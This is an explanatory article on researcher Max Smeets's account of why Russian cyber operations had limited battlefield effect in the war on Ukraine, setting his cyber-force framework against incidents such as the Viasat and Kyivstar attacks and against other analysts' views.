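# Max Smeets on the limited effect of Russian cyber operations in the war on Ukraine

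## What was expected of Russian cyberattacks in 2022, and what happened?

Max Smeets is a researcher at ETH Zurich who studies cyber conflict, the hacking that states and armed groups use against one another. *Dr Max Smeets*, his profile at the London defence think tank RUSI, also lists him as co-director of Virtual Routes, which runs cybersecurity fellowships in Europe. The profile lists his books *No Shortcuts* (2022), on why states struggle to build military cyber forces, and *Ransom War*, on cybercrime as a threat to national security. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, he has written and spoken about why Russian hacking had less visible effect on the battlefield than many predicted.

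Smeets also co-founded the European Cyber Conflict Research Initiative (ECCRI), which held closed workshops on the war in May 2022 and February 2023, and he co-wrote the reports on both. *Cyber Operations during the 2022 Russian invasion of Ukraine* (ECCRI, 2022), published that July, covers the first workshop, and *The Cyber Dimensions of the Russia-Ukraine War* (Grossman, Kaminska and colleagues, 2023) covers the second. The workshops followed the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to report what was said but not who said it. The reports give the views of unnamed officials, academics and security specialists, which are not necessarily Smeets's own.

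In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets divides hacking operations into two broad kinds. Cyber effect operations aim to disrupt, damage or destroy data or systems, while cyber espionage collects information, usually without the victim noticing. The two can overlap, since spies may erase data to cover their tracks and soldiers may steal data before they destroy anything. Effect operations commonly use wipers, malicious software that erases data so that infected computers stop working.

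The effect of a cyberattack also depends on which computers the hackers reach. Operational technology, which controls physical equipment such as power grids, is harder to attack than office systems because attacking it takes engineering knowledge as well as hacking skill. In 2021, criminals hacked the billing system of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never reached the machinery, but the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. A report that hackers "hit" an energy company can therefore mean anything from a website outage to a power cut.

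### Why many expected a cyber offensive

The expectation was based on Russian hackers' earlier attacks on Ukraine. The best known of these hackers belong to Sandworm, the name security companies give to a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In December 2015, Sandworm broke into several electrical substations and cut power to around 230,000 people for several hours. The Slovak security company ESET calls this the first blackout caused by malware. Another attack cut power in 2016, using a program called Industroyer.

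In 2017, Sandworm released NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but it had no means of unlocking them, and Smeets calls it a wiper in disguise. It spread around the world and caused damage in Russia too. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost access to almost all its records, and Scientific American's *Where Is Russia’s Cyberwar?* (2022) puts the global damage at an estimated US$10 billion.

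British and American officials had warned of Russia's vast cyber capabilities before the invasion, according to The Record's *Lessons learned from Russia's cyberattacks targeting Ukraine* (2022). Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Scientific American that Russia's ability to disrupt an enemy's communications, organisation and supplies led many to expect such tactics. Three weeks into the war, Ukraine's telephone, internet, power and health systems were still intact.

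The earlier attacks were a weaker guide to an invasion than they seemed. The power cuts lasted hours, and NotPetya's costs fell on shipping companies and insurers as well as on Ukraine. Smeets says in the podcast that he "never personally expected that cyber operations would conquer Ukraine", and that expectations before the war may have been mistaken. He said this well into the war, so it is a recollection, not a forecast that anyone can check. He also rejects the idea that little happened in cyberspace.

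### The first hours: HermeticWiper and Viasat

Grossman and colleagues divide the cyber campaign of 2022 into four phases, which broadly match the phases of the ground war. Before the invasion, Russian hackers mainly spied and secured access to networks they might need later. In the week before the invasion, a flood of junk traffic, which Western analysts widely attributed to Russia, made Ukrainian bank websites unreachable. On 23 February the hackers launched HermeticWiper against government agencies and banks. Workshop participants generally agreed that the attackers had timed it to coincide with the invasion. The wiper corrupted data on government computers, but there is no public account of it delaying any decision or troop movement.

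The attack on Viasat, an American company whose KA-SAT satellite supplied broadband to Ukraine and much of Europe, followed within hours. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attackers got in through a misconfigured remote-access device, then moved to the part of the network from which staff ran the service. From there they sent genuine management commands to a large number of home modems at once, which overwrote key data in the modems' memory. Shortly after five in the morning in Kyiv, other modems inside Ukraine had begun flooding the network with traffic, making it hard for customers to stay online. About an hour later, modems across Europe started dropping off in large numbers, and within 45 minutes tens of thousands had gone offline.

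The attack succeeded on its own terms, knocking out most of the modems that had been active in Ukraine on the part of the network it struck. Several thousand customers there lost service, as did tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, and the attack affected 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, according to MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022). The satellite was unharmed. Viasat said that a factory reset would restore the modems and that some customers received a repair over the air, but by 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. Western governments blamed Russia in May 2022. Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out any offensive cyber operations, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*.

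The attack's effect on Ukraine's army is much less clear. Viasat said that the government users it managed directly were unaffected. However, Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022) reported that Reuters had found contracts showing that KA-SAT had connected Ukrainian military and police units. In March 2022 the Ukrainian cybersecurity official Victor Zhora spoke of a "huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war", and the phrase became the standard evidence for a military effect. Zhora later corrected that reading in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, saying that he had meant the loss of a backup and that the main channels kept working.

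Zhora had a reason to play down the damage, and there are no public records from the units concerned. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, considers it plausible but unconfirmed that the Viasat attack further weakened front-line communications, which Russian jamming was already disrupting around Kyiv. The public evidence does not seem to support a firmer conclusion. The workshop participants also disagreed about whether the attack was planned at the strategic level.

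### Industroyer2 and the rest of 2022

The second phase ran from the invasion to April. Russian hackers released several wipers on Ukrainian networks, apparently to disrupt government work. They also targeted the power supply with Industroyer2, a new version of the 2016 malware. According to the workshop report, it reused only one module of the original.

It targeted high-voltage substations belonging to a Ukrainian energy company, and the attackers had set it to cut the power on the evening of 8 April. Four days later, Ukraine's computer emergency team and ESET announced that defenders had stopped it, and officials said that no customers lost electricity. MIT Technology Review reported at the time that the Ukrainian team had described nine substations as temporarily switched off in an earlier, confidential document. Zhora called that document preliminary and mistaken. Even if it was accurate,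 the interruption was short, and nobody has shown that it affected the fighting.

From May to September the hackers turned back towards espionage and tried to gain footholds in networks of strategic value. Destructive attacks became relatively rare. The wiper they used most in these months was CaddyWiper, a small and simple program that they could alter quickly. It usually spread through the settings administrators use to manage all the Windows computers in an organisation. Carnegie dates the decline earlier, finding that destructive attacks fell in number, impact and novelty within the first several weeks of the war, though they stayed far above peacetime levels.

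Destructive cyberattacks picked up again in October and continued until the end of the year. As Ukraine pressed its counteroffensive, the hackers launched three wipers in parallel against water systems and other critical infrastructure. In several cases they appeared to be using access they had gained months before.

The clearest wartime success against operational technology also came in this phase. In November 2023 the security company Mandiant reported that Sandworm had caused a power outage in Ukraine on 10 October 2022. The hackers had reached the software that controlled a utility's substations and used its own commands, probably to open the circuit breakers. Two days later they ran a new version of CaddyWiper on the utility's office network. The outage coincided with a wave of missile strikes on infrastructure across the country. Mandiant did not name the utility or say how many people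 lost power or for how long, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the damage the hackers caused and how much the missiles did. The host of Hear This Idea suggested to Smeets that Sandworm had tried and failed to take part of the grid offline during the war, which is true of the April 2022 attempt but not of the October attack.

### From Kyivstar to the attacks of 2026

The most disruptive cyberattack on Ukrainian civilians after 2022 struck Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, on 12 December 2023. About 24 million subscribers lost service, many of them for days. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters in January 2024 that the attackers had wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers after at least seven months inside the network, and that he was fairly sure they were Sandworm. He also said the attack had no great effect on the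 armed forces, which did not depend on commercial operators. The claim about the armed forces is a Ukrainian official's account, but the damage to Kyivstar is beyond dispute.

Smaller destructive attacks have continued. In July 2025 a Russian-aligned espionage group got into a Ukrainian grain logistics company with a phishing email. ESET's researchers believe it then passed its access to Sandworm, which wiped data there in September (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian hackers teamed up to wipe data at Ukrainian grain firm*). The case became public only in October 2026.

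On 29 December 2025 hackers attacked the energy sector of Poland, one of Ukraine's main supporters. According to CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, the targets included wind and solar farms, a large heat and power plant, and a manufacturer. It later found that the attackers had also reached a second heat and power plant. Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland’s energy infrastructure* explains that the attackers disabled communications and remote control at some of the more than 30 renewable sites they targeted, but electricity generation and heat supply continued. ESET knew of no successful disruption, according to Paganini (2026) in *Russia-linked Sandworm APT implicated in major cyber attack on Poland’s power grid*, which is accurate for the power supply but overlooks the operators who lost contact with their equipment. ESET named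 Sandworm as the attacker with medium confidence. CERT Polska pointed to another Russian group, Berserk Bear, according to the encyclopedia entry *2025 cyberattack on Polish power grid*.

Bloomberg found that other groups linked to Moscow have done physical damage in the West since 2022, according to Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories* (2026). They broke into poorly secured industrial systems at water facilities, factories and food companies, where pipes burst, food spoiled and fires broke out. These findings are evidence that Russian-linked hackers can cause physical harm, but the damage was far from the front.

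On 1 November 2026, people in Kyiv received false warnings of radiation, a chemical threat and street fighting through Air Alert, an app that millions of Ukrainians use for warnings of incoming missiles and drones. Its developers switched off notifications and briefly suspended the service. They restored the basic alerts by early the next day. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps* that the national warning system kept working throughout. A previously unknown group claimed the attack. Ukraine's air force said that the enemy was probably behind it, but nobody has publicly tied the group to the GRU.

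### What the attack counts measure

Russia carried out nearly 800 cyberattacks between the start of the full-scale war and July 2022, according to the Ukrainian official Yuriy Shchygol, quoted by The Record. That was three times as many as in the same period a year before. By early 2023 security companies had identified at least 16 different wipers. These two figures are often used to show the scale of the campaign. They show that Russian hackers were active in the war and are good evidence of a high tempo, but they provide very little information about military effect.

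One reason is that "cyberattack" is a loose unit of counting. Some participants in the 2023 workshop warned that the word covers both defaced websites and attacks on physical machinery, so a total gives each the same weight. A count of wipers is also flawed, because it measures programs rather than victims and rises whenever hackers discard one tool and write another. Smeets describes many of the early wipers as simple, throwaway tools.

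The number of known attacks also depends on who reports them. Smeets has the impression that Ukraine's government was much keener to publicise attacks at the start of the war than it is now, and he says large technology companies have stopped publishing long reports on them. A fall in known attacks could therefore result from less reporting as easily as from Russian restraint.

The number of cyberattacks can be a poor measure of the damage they cause. A tally of cyberattacks on the power sector would count the outage of October 2022 as one attack and the defacement of a website in December 2026 as another. In the 2026 case, pro-Russian hackers replaced the home page of Kyiv's electricity distributor with a propaganda image, and residents could not use the site to look up the blackout schedule. There was no sign that the hack affected the electricity supply, according to *Russian hackers target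 Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026). Some residents had power for only two to three hours that day because Russian strikes had damaged the energy system.

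## How does Smeets explain the limited effect of Russia's cyber operations?

In *No Shortcuts*, Smeets argues that a state willing to launch cyber operations must first build the capacity for them. The book came out in May 2022, less than three months after the invasion, so he had probably worked out its argument before the war. The essay he drew from it that month, *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (2022), does not mention the invasion. In September 2022, the Carnegie Endowment connected the argument to the war in its notice for *Why States Struggle to Develop a Military Cyber-Force*, a public conversation between Smeets and Carnegie researcher Jon Bateman. According to the notice, even the leading cyber powers strain to turn their capabilities into battlefield victories, "as Russia has found in Ukraine". Smeets has since applied similar reasoning to the war himself.

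In the Hear This Idea interview, Smeets says he is not an expert on Russia and does not know exactly how its government approves cyberattacks. Most of the detailed claims about Russia's hackers come instead from the two ECCRI workshops.

### Why precise attacks are hard

Smeets says that the hard task in hacking is to produce a specific effect on a specific target at a specific time. He calls untargeted attacks, in which the hackers care little about the exact effect or timing, "actually quite easy to pull off" and says that a single hacking course is enough preparation for them.

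He explains the difference with the example of a burglar who wants a handbag. On a quiet, dark evening, the burglar can walk down a street, find a parked car with a bag inside, smash the window with a hammer and run. Now suppose the burglar must take the bag at 2 PM from a particular car, identified by its licence plate, while somebody is driving it. The burglar has to find out where the car will be and get close to it while it moves. The burglar must also break the window at the first attempt, because other people may have planned their next step around the theft. The burglar steals a handbag in both cases, but the preparation is completely different.

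An army usually needs a cyber operation to hit a particular target at a particular time. Wiper malware that erases computers in whichever Ukrainian offices have weak security does some harm on any day of the war. But cutting the power to a command post before an assault helps only if it works in time, and a commander who cannot count on that will probably use artillery instead.

Smeets says in the same interview that cyber operations "fail all the time at different stages". Hackers may never get into the network they want. Once inside, they may alert the defenders before they have done anything. They may also bungle the destructive step, for example by wiping a server incorrectly. They can also make mistakes in setting up the computers through which they send commands and collect stolen data. Anyone who breaks into those computers can watch what the attackers are doing.

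These risks compound. The numbers in this example are invented and do not come from Smeets. Suppose an attack takes five steps: getting in, staying hidden, keeping the control servers running, triggering the effect, and doing so on time. If the hackers have an 80% chance of succeeding at each step, and the steps are independent, the whole attack has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of success. Even with a 95% chance at each step, it would fail more than a fifth of the time.

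By the same arithmetic, hackers who do not mind which target they hit are much more likely to succeed. With ten similar targets and a 33% chance against each, they have about a 98% chance of at least one success. The steps of a real operation are not independent, since a skilled team tends to do well at all of them. Hackers can also often retry a failed break-in, though an army that needs to disable one substation on a particular morning has much less opportunity to do so.

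### What a cyber force needs

Smeets sorts the requirements of a military cyber force into five elements, which he calls PETIO: people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organisation. An exploit uses a software flaw to get into a system or gain more control over it. The toolset is the software that hackers use, including wipers. Infrastructure covers the servers and facilities used in an operation, and organisation is how the parts of the force work together.

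Smeets puts people first among the five elements. In the essay, he lists the technical staff who find flaws, write and test the malware, and run the operation, along with linguists, lawyers, strategists and "targeteers", who propose targets and estimate the collateral damage. Analysts who know the country are also needed to predict how the people in the target network will react. The other four elements depend on these people. Jake Sepich, in American University's *Book Review* of *No Shortcuts*, writes that Smeets ranks them first for this reason, since a force without talented staff cannot carry out operations at all.

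Skilled people are also difficult to train and keep. Smeets says in the interview that hackers can lose skills they do not use, so a unit that once carried out an impressive operation might be unable to repeat it ten years later, even with the same staff. Armed forces like routine because it makes results predictable, but hacking often depends on doing something the victim does not expect.

Smeets considers exploits perhaps the least important of the five elements, although they get the most public attention, especially zero-days, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker. Most operations, particularly military ones, rely on flaws that are already public, because organisations are slow to repair their systems. According to his essay, makers of industrial control systems take an average of 150 days to issue a fix, and their customers can then take a long time to install it. His example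 is the 2016 power cut in Ukraine, in which Sandworm used a known flaw in Siemens relays, which protect electrical equipment from faults.

Infrastructure can be expensive. Smeets distinguishes the control infrastructure hackers use during an attack, such as phishing sites and command servers, from the preparatory infrastructure they build beforehand. They usually have to abandon the control infrastructure after a failed operation. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 American presidential election. Preparatory infrastructure includes maps of possible target networks and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for training and testing. The quality of these ranges varies enormously. Smeets says that many European ranges cost a few million and can simulate real environments only in a very limited way, while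 the US Army is investing a billion in one.

Operational technology raises all of these requirements, because a force may have to recruit engineers and give them somewhere to test their work. Smeets's main example is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel allegedly used to destroy uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The attackers mapped the plant, rebuilt part of it with centrifuges from Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, and repeatedly tested the code on them. Sandworm has also been able to learn from its repeated attacks on Ukraine's power grid. Smeets says its methods have improved as it has come to understand how that grid works.

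A cyberattack can succeed technically but change nothing important. Smeets gives the hypothetical case of American hackers who wipe an Iranian oil company's servers without changing Iran's foreign policy. The Kyivstar attack, which by Ukraine's account hurt civilians far more than the army, may be a wartime example.

### Planning, the GRU and its contractors

Outsiders cannot easily judge how far Russia lacked these elements in 2022. Participants in the 2023 workshop generally agreed that its forces may not have been well prepared before the invasion, though they thought the hackers had since worked with remarkable speed and flexibility. Chatham House, a London think tank, similarly concludes that the war took an unexpected direction and that Russia's cyber forces may have lacked plans for a long conflict and squandered their early advantages.

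Smeets's framework helps explain why a lack of planning would have mattered. Hackers may need months to get into a valuable network and prepare an attack, and they often lose that access when they use it. A force that uses up much of its access in the first weeks has to rebuild it while the enemy is on alert. This is an inference from his general argument, since nobody outside Russia knows how much access its hackers held on the day of the invasion.

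The 2023 participants also discussed how Russia organises its hackers. The most important services are the FSB and the GRU. The FSB, the domestic security service, was long the main Russian actor in cyberspace and has increasingly worked abroad, while the GRU has led the wartime attacks. Participants said the differences between the two services' doctrines and methods remain poorly understood. This is partly because outsiders have limited knowledge, but Grossman and colleagues also describe the GRU's own doctrine as inconsistent.

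Some participants said that the GRU suffered from bureaucratic in-fighting. Its role in cyberspace had grown rapidly over the previous decade, and participants thought it felt pressure to justify this growth. Several added that its record of reckless attacks may have weakened Russia's own trust in its hackers. The pressure to impress the leadership could explain the large number of quick attacks. If so, some of them may have served the GRU's standing more than the army's needs. This account is plausible, but there are no public Russian documents to check it against.

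Russia had taken formal steps to combine cyber and military operations. The GRU set up a force for information operations in 2014, and groups meant to integrate cyber operations took part in a military exercise in 2016, giving them up to six years of practice before the invasion. Participants generally agreed that some units were well drilled and others much less so, and several doubted that the new structures had made the force as a whole more professional. Changes in military command may also have made planning harder. A new commander has often meant a new cyber strategy, and General Valery Gerasimov took over the war effort from General Sergei Surovikin in January 2023.

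The GRU also relies heavily on people outside its ranks. According to Grossman and colleagues, these include contractors, other groups with ties to the state, and "hacktivists", who say they hack for political causes. Several participants said that this network was expanding quickly as the war went on, which made it harder to coordinate. In PETIO terms, Russia was gaining people, but its organisation was weakening as a result.

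### Reserves, burnout and disposable wipers

Participants in the 2022 workshop considered whether Russia was holding back its best cyber weapons. According to The Record, the workshop report concluded that Russian operations had been relatively unsophisticated and had sometimes just reworked known malware. It also concluded that Russia may have had no "reserve" capability, because it would have attacked more aggressively at the start of the invasion if it could have. More destructive attacks remained possible, according to the report, because the hackers still had access to Ukrainian systems.

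This reasoning assumes that Russia wanted to do as much damage as possible in the first days. By February 2023 the participants no longer agreed on this. They broadly expected Russia to keep using simple malware in the coming months, but disagreed about why. Some thought the GRU lacked the resources to develop a complex wiper during the war, while others believed Russia might be saving better malware for later. A few suspected that it had grown more careful about when to "burn" its best tools, since defenders can study a tool once hackers have used it. Later attacks have not settled the question. The power cut of October 2022 and the Kyivstar attack proved that Russian hackers could still do serious damage, but they could have prepared both after the war began.

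The two workshops agreed more closely on burnout. Experts at the 2022 meeting expected many Russian hackers to burn out, because it is hard to keep skilled staff motivated at such a pace for long. The Record linked this to a 2018 survey by Josiah Dykstra and Celeste Lyn Paul of the US Department of Defense, which found that fatigue and frustration mount when an operation lasts more than five hours. The survey makes the expectation reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the GRU's staff were burning out. In early 2023, the second workshop report still described burnout as a looming problem.

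The best-documented change is the switch to simple, disposable wipers, which Smeets says the hackers developed "quick and dirty" for a specific purpose. The 2023 participants saw the same pattern and expected more of it. These "pure wipers" do not spread by themselves, so they are less likely than NotPetya to reach other countries. The GRU can also build and launch them without diverting many staff or resources from more complex malware. Participants agreed that commercial ransomware, which is cheap and easy to obtain, would probably become more common for similar reasons.

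Simple wipers suit a force under pressure, but they limit what it can achieve. An ordinary wiper can erase an office's computers, but the victim can often restore them from backups. Operating a substation, as hackers did in October 2022, requires other skills and tools. This fits Smeets's general argument, because the GRU could produce many easy attacks quickly but far fewer precise ones. However, participants did not agree on whether the GRU used simple wipers by necessity or by choice.

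### Did cyber and kinetic attacks work together?

Hacking that does little damage by itself could still matter if it helps a kinetic attack succeed, meaning one that uses physical force, such as a missile strike, artillery fire or a ground assault. The 2023 participants disagreed about how far Russia coordinated its hacking with kinetic attacks, except in the case of HermeticWiper's launch.

Some participants saw a pattern in the timing of Russia's cyber operations. As the fighting moved to the Donbas in eastern Ukraine, Russian hackers broke into webcams along the Ukrainian border, apparently for surveillance. They also targeted Delta, an application in which the Ukrainian military combines battlefield information from satellites, sensors, soldiers and civilians. Some participants also said that the hackers had gained the access they used during Ukraine's counteroffensive months earlier,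 and had deliberately saved it so that their attacks would accompany the military campaign.

Others thought that much of the apparent coordination was chance or opportunism, and the evidence allows for that. A footnote in the workshop report cites a Microsoft official who dated the webcam hacking to January 2022, before the invasion, so it is weak evidence that the hackers were following the war's move to the east. Old access is also ambiguous, because hackers might save it for a planned offensive or collect whatever access they can get and use it when an order comes. Participants agreed that an operation can be both opportunistic and strategic, and conceded that outsiders will probably never know for certain how much Russia planned.

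One participant said that combined arms operations, in which different parts of an army closely support one another, are very difficult, and that Russia was still experimenting with ways to pair hacking and physical force. The German think tank SWP attributes the difficulty to the uncertain effects of cyberattacks, the risk that they spread, the time it takes to develop malware, and the different speeds of hacking and conventional fighting. Smeets also seems to think that coordination was weak at first, since he told Hear This Idea that people could expect Russia to coordinate its cyber and conventional efforts over time in a way it had not at the start of the invasion.

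He also thinks the purpose of the hacking has changed in the later stages of the war, with Russia perhaps concentrating less on effect operations and more on enabling operations, which help other forces to act. For example, footage from a hacked security camera could show a drone crew where to strike. Participants in the 2023 workshop agreed that analysts should look at how hacking supports other forces, not only at whether it can replace a missile. They noted that even if every kinetic attack had followed a cyberattack, it would be unclear what that proved.

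### How well the argument fits Russia

*No Shortcuts* is largely about why so many states have cyber commands but so few use them to attack. According to American University's review, Smeets counts only seven countries, including Russia, that have carried out cyber effect operations. He attributes the difference to states' capabilities and the legal, political and organisational constraints on using them. States with high capabilities and few constraints are the most likely to act.

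Smeets says that Russian cyber units, unlike many Western commands, are typically "quite unconstrained" by law or organisation. They also have combat experience, which he considers valuable. Some NATO members' cyber units have never carried out an effect operation and can practise only on a cyber range, while Russian hackers have spent years testing their methods on real networks. Smeets agreed with the podcast host's suggestion that Russia's failures do not show that its hackers are weaker than NATO's.

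Russia places few legal limits on its hackers, so the book's discussion of lawyers and peacetime mandates explains very little about Russia, but its discussion of technical difficulty still applies. Having few legal limits lets a state attack almost anything, which helps most with untargeted attacks. It does not help hackers understand a particular substation or stay hidden inside it until the right hour. The book also contrasts "tools-based" targeting, in which a state strikes whatever its existing tools can reach, with "target-based" operations, which require detailed knowledge of the victim and purpose-built software. Russia's disposable wipers look more like the tools-based approach. Smeets associates that approach with states that have few constraints but relatively low capabilities, so Russia, with its experienced hackers, fits the category only partly.

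Russia may also face limits that are practical rather than legal. Participants in the 2023 workshop agreed that nothing seemed off limits to the GRU, and generally thought it would attack even a hospital if its leaders asked. But some said it might avoid such targets for fear of escalation with NATO. Participants also debated whether the GRU left some targets alone because it could not guarantee that a cyberattack would have a narrow and decisive effect.

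## Where do other analysts agree and disagree with him?

Most analysts agree with Smeets that cyber operations have not decided the war in Ukraine. They disagree about how much Russia attempted, why it achieved so little, and whether the same would happen in another war. Smeets and Bateman discussed *No Shortcuts* three months before Bateman published his own study of the war. RUSI's *The Challenge of Building a Military Cyber Force* is a recording of another discussion of the book. Apart from these discussions, Smeets does not appear to have debated these analysts in print, so most of the answers he might give them are inferences from his general argument.

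### How much did Russia do?

In an April 2022 Foreign Affairs article, David Cattler and Daniel Black, two NATO intelligence officials, called the claim that Russia had done little in cyberspace a "dangerous misdiagnosis". They believed that Russia had run a coordinated campaign to give its forces an early advantage. They wrote that on the day of the invasion, Russia used more destructive malware than all other cyber powers combined normally use in a year. The victims included government agencies, military institutions, emergency services, energy companies and arms manufacturers.

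Cattler and Black thought these targets fitted a "thunder run", a rapid attack meant to spread chaos and avoid a long war. They also argued that Russia's hackers were better prepared than the rest of its forces, because hackers break into networks in peacetime and so need no special order to get ready for war. In their view, Russia had avoided causing mass blackouts because it expected to win quickly and probably needed Ukraine's infrastructure for its own troops.

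Their evidence is stronger on the number of attacks than on the effects. They relied on Zhora's early remark about the Viasat attack, which he later corrected. Their explanation for the lack of blackouts also looks weaker in hindsight. From October 2022 Russia clearly wanted to cut Ukraine's power, but did so mostly with missiles and drones. Kerr (2023), in *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine*, quotes a finding from Schulze and Kerttunen's *Cyber Operations in Russia's War against Ukraine* (2023) that conventional bombing shut down more than 40% of the power grid. Hackers caused only one known outage that autumn, at a single utility.

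Smeets agrees with Cattler and Black that a lot happened in cyberspace, but he could answer that most of it was easy to do. The opening attacks are harder to explain this way, because HermeticWiper and the Viasat attack came within hours of the invasion. He could reply, consistently with his argument, that Russia chose the invasion date and had months to prepare. Later in the war, its hackers had to keep up with events that neither side fully controlled.

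In a 2023 workshop report, Grossman, Smeets and their colleagues moved closer to Cattler and Black's view of how much Russia had used cyber operations. They wrote that later research had weakened the early scepticism and that Russia had used cyber operations on an unprecedented scale. They also cited Black's later study of Ukraine's cyber defences. They did not conclude that the operations were decisive, and they noted that the impact is hard to measure. Cattler and Black did not call the operations decisive either. They described cyber operations as Russia's "biggest military success to date", but wrote that no single domain of warfare decides a war on its own.

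Kerr argues that the two sides often measure different things. Technical specialists in governments and security companies tend to describe what the hackers did, while outside analysts tend to ask whether it helped Russia win. A campaign can be huge and have little effect, so both sides may be right. They also work from different information, because much of the evidence is secret. Bateman (2022), in *Russia’s Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, similarly complains that sceptics often ask whether hackers paralysed Ukraine, a very high bar, while their opponents point to any sign of coordination with kinetic attacks, however small the result.

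The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested the idea of a thunder run with data. Its *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* compares 47 publicly attributed Russian incidents between 29 November 2021 and 9 May 2022 with 28 that Russia started against Ukraine between 2000 and 2020. The 47 were collected using reports from Microsoft and the Ukrainian government. On a severity scale from 0, for no activity, to 10, for mass deaths, none of the earlier incidents scored above 5.

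The number of documented intrusions rose by 75%, but the study concludes overall that the attacks did not become more severe, and its detailed results report a statistically significant fall in severity. Of the 47 wartime incidents, 57.4% were disruptive attacks and 21.3% were espionage. Only four (8.5%) targeted the military, compared with 11% before the war. CSIS concluded that the thunder run "never materialized" and that Russia seemed to struggle to combine hacking with conventional operations.

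These results fit Smeets's argument, since a force under pressure can launch more attacks without getting better at the difficult ones. But the data have serious limits. They end in early May 2022, so they exclude the destructive attacks of that autumn and the attack on Kyivstar. Some of the recorded increase may also reflect much closer monitoring by Microsoft and the Ukrainian government. The researchers assumed that known incidents are representative of hidden ones, although both armies have good reasons to hide the incidents that matter most to them.

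The study also includes very few attacks on military targets. It compares about three incidents (11 per cent of 28) with four, so a moderate shift towards military targets could easily go unnoticed. Cattler and Black could add that a few serious attacks barely change the average severity across 47 incidents. The CSIS data are therefore good evidence against a general rise in severity, but much weaker evidence against a coordinated opening attack.

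### Why did it achieve so little?

Lennart Maschmeyer and Myriam Dunn Cavelty, two of Smeets's colleagues at ETH Zurich's Center for Security Studies, think cyber operations have a limited effect mainly because of how hacking works. In *Goodbye Cyberwar* (2022), they argue that hackers face a "trilemma" between speed, intensity and control. Hackers have to take over systems that other people designed and operate, without anyone noticing. Working faster leaves less time to learn how a system behaves, so the effects tend to be weaker or harder to control. Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty conclude that cyber operations are usually "too slow, too weak, or too volatile" for war.

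Russia's earlier attacks illustrate this. Ukrainian engineers restored power within six hours in 2015 and within 75 minutes in 2016. NotPetya did far more damage, but only because the hackers lost control of it. Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty see the same pattern in the first months of 2022, when the wipers were quick but weak, Industroyer2 failed, and the Viasat attack spread across Europe.

Maschmeyer had made this case before the invasion. In *There Is No Cyber 'Shock and Awe'*, published in War on the Rocks on 8 February 2022, he and the political scientist Nadiya Kostyuk predicted that military force would remain Russia's main instrument and that hacking would be secondary. Their forecast has held up well and, unlike Smeets's recollection of his own expectations, was published in advance.

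Smeets agrees with Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty that precise attacks are difficult, but he puts more weight on how a state can address this by building a better force. Stuxnet fits both accounts. It needed long preparation, as the trilemma predicts, but the attackers had the resources for it and did physical damage. If Smeets is right, a richer or better-prepared force can get more intensity and control in the same amount of time. Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty give much less reason to expect this.

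The security specialist Dave Aitel objected in written notes on *Goodbye Cyberwar* that "significant strategic value" has no clear definition, which makes it almost pointless to argue about. He thought a better title would be "Goodbye cyberwar, hello integrated cyber operations". The vagueness matters when judging the Viasat attack. Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty rate its strategic value as negligible and say it had no impact on Ukraine's military communications, which the public evidence cannot prove. Smeets can avoid this problem by asking only whether the hackers hit the right target at the right time. In the Viasat attack they largely did, though its military benefit is unclear.

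Another reason, Nadiya Kostyuk and Erik Gartzke argue in *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), is that hacking and fighting serve different ends. Armies can seize territory and destroy equipment, while hacking is most useful for stealing secrets and influencing opinion. Kostyuk and Gartzke analysed conventional and cyber campaigns between rival states from 2000 to 2010 and found that states rarely used hacking to replace or support conventional operations. In War on the Rocks, Maschmeyer and Kostyuk similarly report that tests on thousands of cyber and military operations in Ukraine from 2014 to 2016 found no significant correlation between the two in either direction.

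Kostyuk and Gartzke argue that in 2022 Russia had more to gain from Ukraine's networks if they kept working than if they were disabled. Russia could listen to conversations, spread disinformation and use the networks for its own communications. Some Russian troops had such poor maps that they relied on Google Maps. Kostyuk and Gartzke doubt that Ukraine's defences were the main obstacle, because the known attacks looked hasty. They also doubt that Russia was saving its best cyber weapons, because its army did so badly in the first weeks that there could hardly have been a better time to use them.

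Kostyuk and Gartzke challenge Smeets most directly when they claim that Russia probably had access to many more targets than it damaged. If so, Russia may have chosen not to attack them, and a lack of capacity would explain much less of the limited effect. Smeets could reply that getting into a network is only one step in an attack, and that knowing how to produce a particular effect is often harder. Later events also count against the idea that Russia preferred to leave networks running, since its hackers cut power in October 2022 and took down Kyivstar in 2023. Kostyuk and Gartzke could answer that by then Russia no longer expected to take over the country within days, so its calculation had changed.

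Their global data are also old. According to American University's review of *No Shortcuts*, Smeets describes three periods in which military cyber organisations spread, and the second began in 2011. The dataset therefore ends before most of this growth, and before Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian grid. The 2014–2016 data are more relevant, but they mostly cover low-level disruption and cannot show what a major power would do with months to prepare for an invasion.

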